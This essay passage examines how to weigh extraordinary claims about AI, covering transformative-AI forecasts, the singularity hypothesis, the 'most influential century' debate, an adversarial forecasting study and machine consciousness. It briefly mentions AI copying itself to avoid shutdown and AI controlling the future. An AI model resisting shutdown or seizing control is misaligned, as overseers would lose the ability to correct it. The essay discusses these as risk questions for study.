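But the rule gives a very generous chance of success to anything people have only just begun to attempt. If somebody started building a time machine last year and failed, the rule gives them a one in three chance of finishing this year. So it makes sense only for goals that we already have some reason to think are achievable. AI meets that condition much better than time travel does, because human brains show that a physical system can do science.

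Current forecasts about AI can also be compared with earlier ones, many of which were far too optimistic. In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky cites a review by his foundation which found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts afterwards described human-level machines as a medium-term prospect. If so, most of the failed forecasts come from one period and are weaker evidence about the reliability of later forecasts. Karnofsky notes that outside experts had checked several of the foundation's studies, but not this one.

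### Does fast growth last?

The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for about two centuries. Transformative AI might make it grow by 100% a year or more, and Karnofsky admits that this makes him especially sceptical that such AI will arrive by 2036. But he points out that growth has mostly sped up over human history. One projection of that longer trend shows growth exploding between 2043 and 2065, although its author advised reading it loosely because the model couldn't fully account for a change as sudden as the industrial revolution.

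David Thorstad, who criticised Yudkowsky over the Bank of Japan, considers such expectations extraordinary. In *Epistemics* (2023), he listed three extraordinary claims that are common in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The claims are that humanity faces a very high risk of extinction or permanent collapse, that this risk may soon fall by many orders of magnitude, and that AI and the world economy may grow extremely fast. Thorstad asked where the extraordinary evidence was. But his worked examples were about UFOs and Japanese monetary policy, so the article doesn't show that the evidence about AI is weak.

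Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argued the point about growth properly. The singularity hypothesis says that AI systems will improve themselves faster and faster until they are far more intelligent than people. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the first doubling of their intelligence takes seven and a half months. They reach a thousand times their starting level shortly before the end of month 18, when the curve goes to infinity. Thorstad says that a claim like this needs many excellent reasons in its favour, and he gives several against it:

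- **Ideas get harder to find.** In the 1950s American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one.
- **One slow step holds up the rest.** If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process becomes only ten times faster.
- **Physical limits get in the way.** The smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
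- **More computing power brings modest gains.** Exponential increases in computing have produced roughly linear improvements in chess, weather prediction and protein folding.

He also cites a 1960 model of world population that matched growth at the time and implied there would be infinitely many people by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

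These are good reasons to doubt that intelligence will keep accelerating through many orders of magnitude. They are weaker against Karnofsky's forecast, which doesn't require such acceleration. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence. He also lists the maxim as the first of five reasons for doubt, but if the low prior odds come from obstacles like these, listing the maxim separately counts the same evidence twice.

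Where Thorstad and Karnofsky do disagree, they are using different reference classes. Thorstad looks at individual growth processes, most of which flatten out. Karnofsky looks at the economy as a whole, which sped up for thousands of years even though particular industries slowed down. Both patterns are real, and people can reasonably disagree about which one AI will follow.

### The most influential time in history

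MacAskill (2019), in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, used the maxim against the larger claim that the most influential time is now. He defined the most influential time as the one when someone who cares about the distant future could do the most good with a given amount of resources. Some people who worry about AI accept the claim because whoever controls the first superintelligent machines, or the machines themselves, might determine everything that happens afterwards.

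MacAskill bases his prior on how long civilisation might last. If it has a 0.01% chance of surviving for a trillion years (10 billion centuries), its expected lifespan is at least a million centuries. Only one century can be the most influential, so he gives ours a prior probability of 1 in a million of being that century, or 1 in 100,000 if only the first tenth are serious candidates.

MacAskill later corrected this step. If civilisation lasts *n* centuries, the prior probability for any one of them is 1/*n*, but the average of 1/*n* isn't the same as 1 divided by the average *n*. Suppose that civilisation is 99.99% likely to last only 5,000 centuries, but the small chance of a much longer future raises the average to over a million. The prior probability for our century is then still about 1 in 5,000. MacAskill explained that he meant to dispute the combined claim that this century is the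 most influential *and* that an enormous future lies ahead, which is still very improbable.

He then asks how strong the evidence could be. If we live at the most influential time, we would certainly see signs of it. But people would also have seen such signs during the rise of Christianity, the Reformation and the world wars. He guesses that at least one century in a hundred looks decisive to those living in it, which limits the likelihood ratio to 100:1. That would raise a prior probability of 1 in 100,000 only to 1 in 1,000. After allowing for other ways our time is unusual, he settles on a probability between 0.1% and 1%, an estimate he calls very unstable.

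The philosopher Toby Ord agreed that the evidence probably couldn't overcome such a low prior, but he thought the prior was wrong. Some events, such as human extinction, can happen only once, and an early one rules out later ones, so earlier centuries should get a higher probability. By Laplace's rule, a species that has gone 2,000 centuries without such an event has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of one in the next century. Ord then measured history in lives instead of centuries. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which raises the chance to about 1 in 20, or 1 in 40 on a variant of the rule.

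Karnofsky's figure comes from a different calculation. He thinks it reasonable to expect civilisation to spread through the galaxy at some point in the next 1,000 centuries, which gives each of them about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one in which this begins. He admits that this is about 100 times lower than the probability he defends. The table shows what each starting point requires:

| Starting point | Prior probability | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 10% |
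|---|---|---|
| **MacAskill: all expected centuries** | 1 in 1,000,000 | 111,000:1 |
| **MacAskill: the first tenth of them** | 1 in 100,000 | 11,000:1 |
| **Ord: centuries of human existence so far** | 1 in 2,000 | 222:1 |
| **Karnofsky: centuries in which expansion might begin** | 1 in 1,000 | 111:1 |
| **Ord: human lives so far** | 1 in 20 | 2:1 |

The choice of reference class changes the evidence needed by a factor of more than 50,000. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100:1 would raise MacAskill's second figure to only 0.1%, but Ord's last one to 84%.

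MacAskill replied that Ord's method felt like pulling a rabbit out of a hat. Its results depend on when the counting starts, and it would have given the first human being a 50% chance of being the strongest person who would ever live. Ord answered that he would use it only where one event rules out later ones, or where nobody knows how many people there will be. He added that MacAskill's method implies almost no chance of extinction in the next century, which also seems wrong.

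Another reader suggested resolving much of this by distinguishing when something first happens from when there is most of it. For example, the first year in which somebody was named Steve probably came much earlier than the year with the most Steves. Ord's prior suits a "first", such as the first irreversible catastrophe, while MacAskill's suits a "most", such as the most influential century. Someone who worries that AI will cause a catastrophe needs only the "first", so they don't have to show that no later generation could have had more influence.

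Karnofsky also objects to this style of argument. Somebody will presumably live in the most important century, and he distrusts any reasoning that would reliably persuade those people that they don't. But people in every other century would reach the right answer by the same reasoning, so it would lead to only one missed warning. Missing that warning may be too serious a mistake to risk, but if so, that is a reason to take precautions.

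Karnofsky also replies to people who want to wait for experts to agree. He concedes that the people discussing these forecasts are few and much alike, but argues that there may be no time to wait, that critics are more likely to find flaws in a claim that people take seriously, and that anyone who always waits for agreement will never notice anything important early. These are good arguments for investigating the forecasts, but they also don't make transformative AI more probable.

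### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, tested whether long discussion could bring the two sides closer to agreement. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, and the other two were specialists. The worried group were all specialists, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by other effective altruists.

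For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the typical worried participant spent 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

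| | Sceptics (median) | Worried group (median) |
|---|---|---|
| **Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start** | 0.10% | 25% |
| **The same, at the end** | 0.12% | 20% |
| **AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100** | 90% | 88% |
| **Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years** | 30% | 40% |
| **Year when AI displaces humans as the main force in the world** | 2450 | 2045 |

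At the start, a typical sceptic would have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of 333:1 to reach the typical worried participant's forecast. By the end, the ratio needed was still about 208:1. Much of this small drop had nothing to do with the discussions. Of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

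The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, and both expected very capable AI this century. They differed mainly about what would happen after that. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The worried group started from the fact that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as many large mammals did when humans reached new continents. AI fits neither comparison well, because it isn't a species that evolved to compete with us, and the slowly changing world of the past had no machines that could outthink people.

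The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might narrow their disagreement. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

Readers of *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, argued about the burden of proof. One wrote that it lies with the worried group, because they predict a break with the past and the sceptics don't. Another said that an argument that fails to persuade people with good forecasting records is probably not good enough. This second view is reasonable if skill at short-range forecasting carries over to forecasts about 2100, but nobody knows whether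 it does. Even at short range, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall in the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scored forecasts that 169 people had made in 2022 on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025.

The study can't show what experts in general believe, since the researchers chose its 22 participants for their disagreement. But it shows that disagreement about belief may matter little for action. One sceptic said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of most people dying. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) similarly argues, against the journal *Nature*, that the bar for taking scientists' warnings about AI seriously should be low. *Nature* had dismissed some of these warnings as "fearmongering narratives".

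### Would faster progress show that AI is dangerous?

Both Karnofsky's forecast and the singularity hypothesis require AI to take over the work of improving AI. Evidence that this is happening would make both less extraordinary, but AI's share of the work doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If AI did a quarter of the research instantly and people took as long as before on the rest, the research overall would go only 1.33 times as fast. This is Thorstad's point about slow steps, which would matter less as AI took over the remaining work.

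A rapid chain of breakthroughs would also require AI to come up with important new ideas, not just carry out people's. If AI systems failed a test of this ability, that would support Thorstad's doubts, but only about the systems tested.

Neither kind of evidence would settle the question of risk, because the risk also depends on what goals AI systems acquire, whether people can control them and whether they could defeat us if they tried. The sceptics of 2023 gave a 90% chance that very capable AI would arrive by 2100, yet put the risk at about 0.1%. Faster progress than they expected would count against their assumption that the world changes slowly, but it wouldn't show that AI systems are dangerous.

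### Could a machine be conscious?

Many forecasts about AI will eventually prove right or wrong, but it may never be possible to tell whether an AI system is conscious, meaning that it has experiences such as pain. People on either side of that question can use the maxim. Some can say it would be extraordinary for a computer program to feel anything, while others can say it would be extraordinary for feeling to require living cells, when so many other things brains do have turned out not to require them.

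Each of them can name a reference class. The first may compare a chatbot with other computer programs, such as spreadsheets, which hardly anyone thinks are conscious. The second may compare it with things that can hold a conversation, which until recently were all human. They can't use Laplace's rule to choose between these classes, because it requires a record of past outcomes. We have such a record for falling lead, but no test of a program for consciousness has given an answer that everyone accepts.

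The likelihood ratio is just as hard to estimate. Suppose a chatbot says that it is afraid of being switched off. It has learned from human writing, in which people often describe their fears, so it might well say this whether or not it feels anything. If the sentence is equally likely in both cases, the ratio is 1:1 and the sentence is no evidence either way. A denial is no better as evidence, because developers can train a chatbot to deny having feelings. An injured animal that tends its wound is more persuasive, partly because it didn't learn to do so from descriptions of pain.

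Looking inside the machine doesn't avoid the problem. According to one prominent theory, a brain is conscious because it has a "global workspace", which gathers information and broadcasts it to the brain's other parts. Suppose researchers find a similar workspace in an AI system, and that two people who both began with a 1% probability that the system was conscious hear about it:

| | Believes the workspace theory | Thinks the workspace is irrelevant |
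|---|---|---|
| **Chance of finding a workspace if the system is conscious** | 95% | 30% |
| **Chance of finding one if it isn't** | 5% | 30% |
| **Likelihood ratio** | 19:1 | 1:1 |
| **Probability of consciousness afterwards** | 16% | 1% |

These numbers are invented, but they show why this dispute differs from the one about precognition. Bem and his critics had very different prior odds, but they agreed that a high score in a well-run experiment would favour precognition, so they could write down beforehand what each result would mean. The two people in the table can't do that, and asking for stronger evidence doesn't help, because a clearer view of the workspace would still leave the second person at 1:1.

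They would make more progress with an observation that both consider more likely if the system is conscious. For example, engineers could remove every mention of feelings and experience from a system's training text. If the system then began to describe an inner life, it couldn't simply be repeating what people had written. The second person might suspect that the engineers had missed some passages, but both people could search the text to check.
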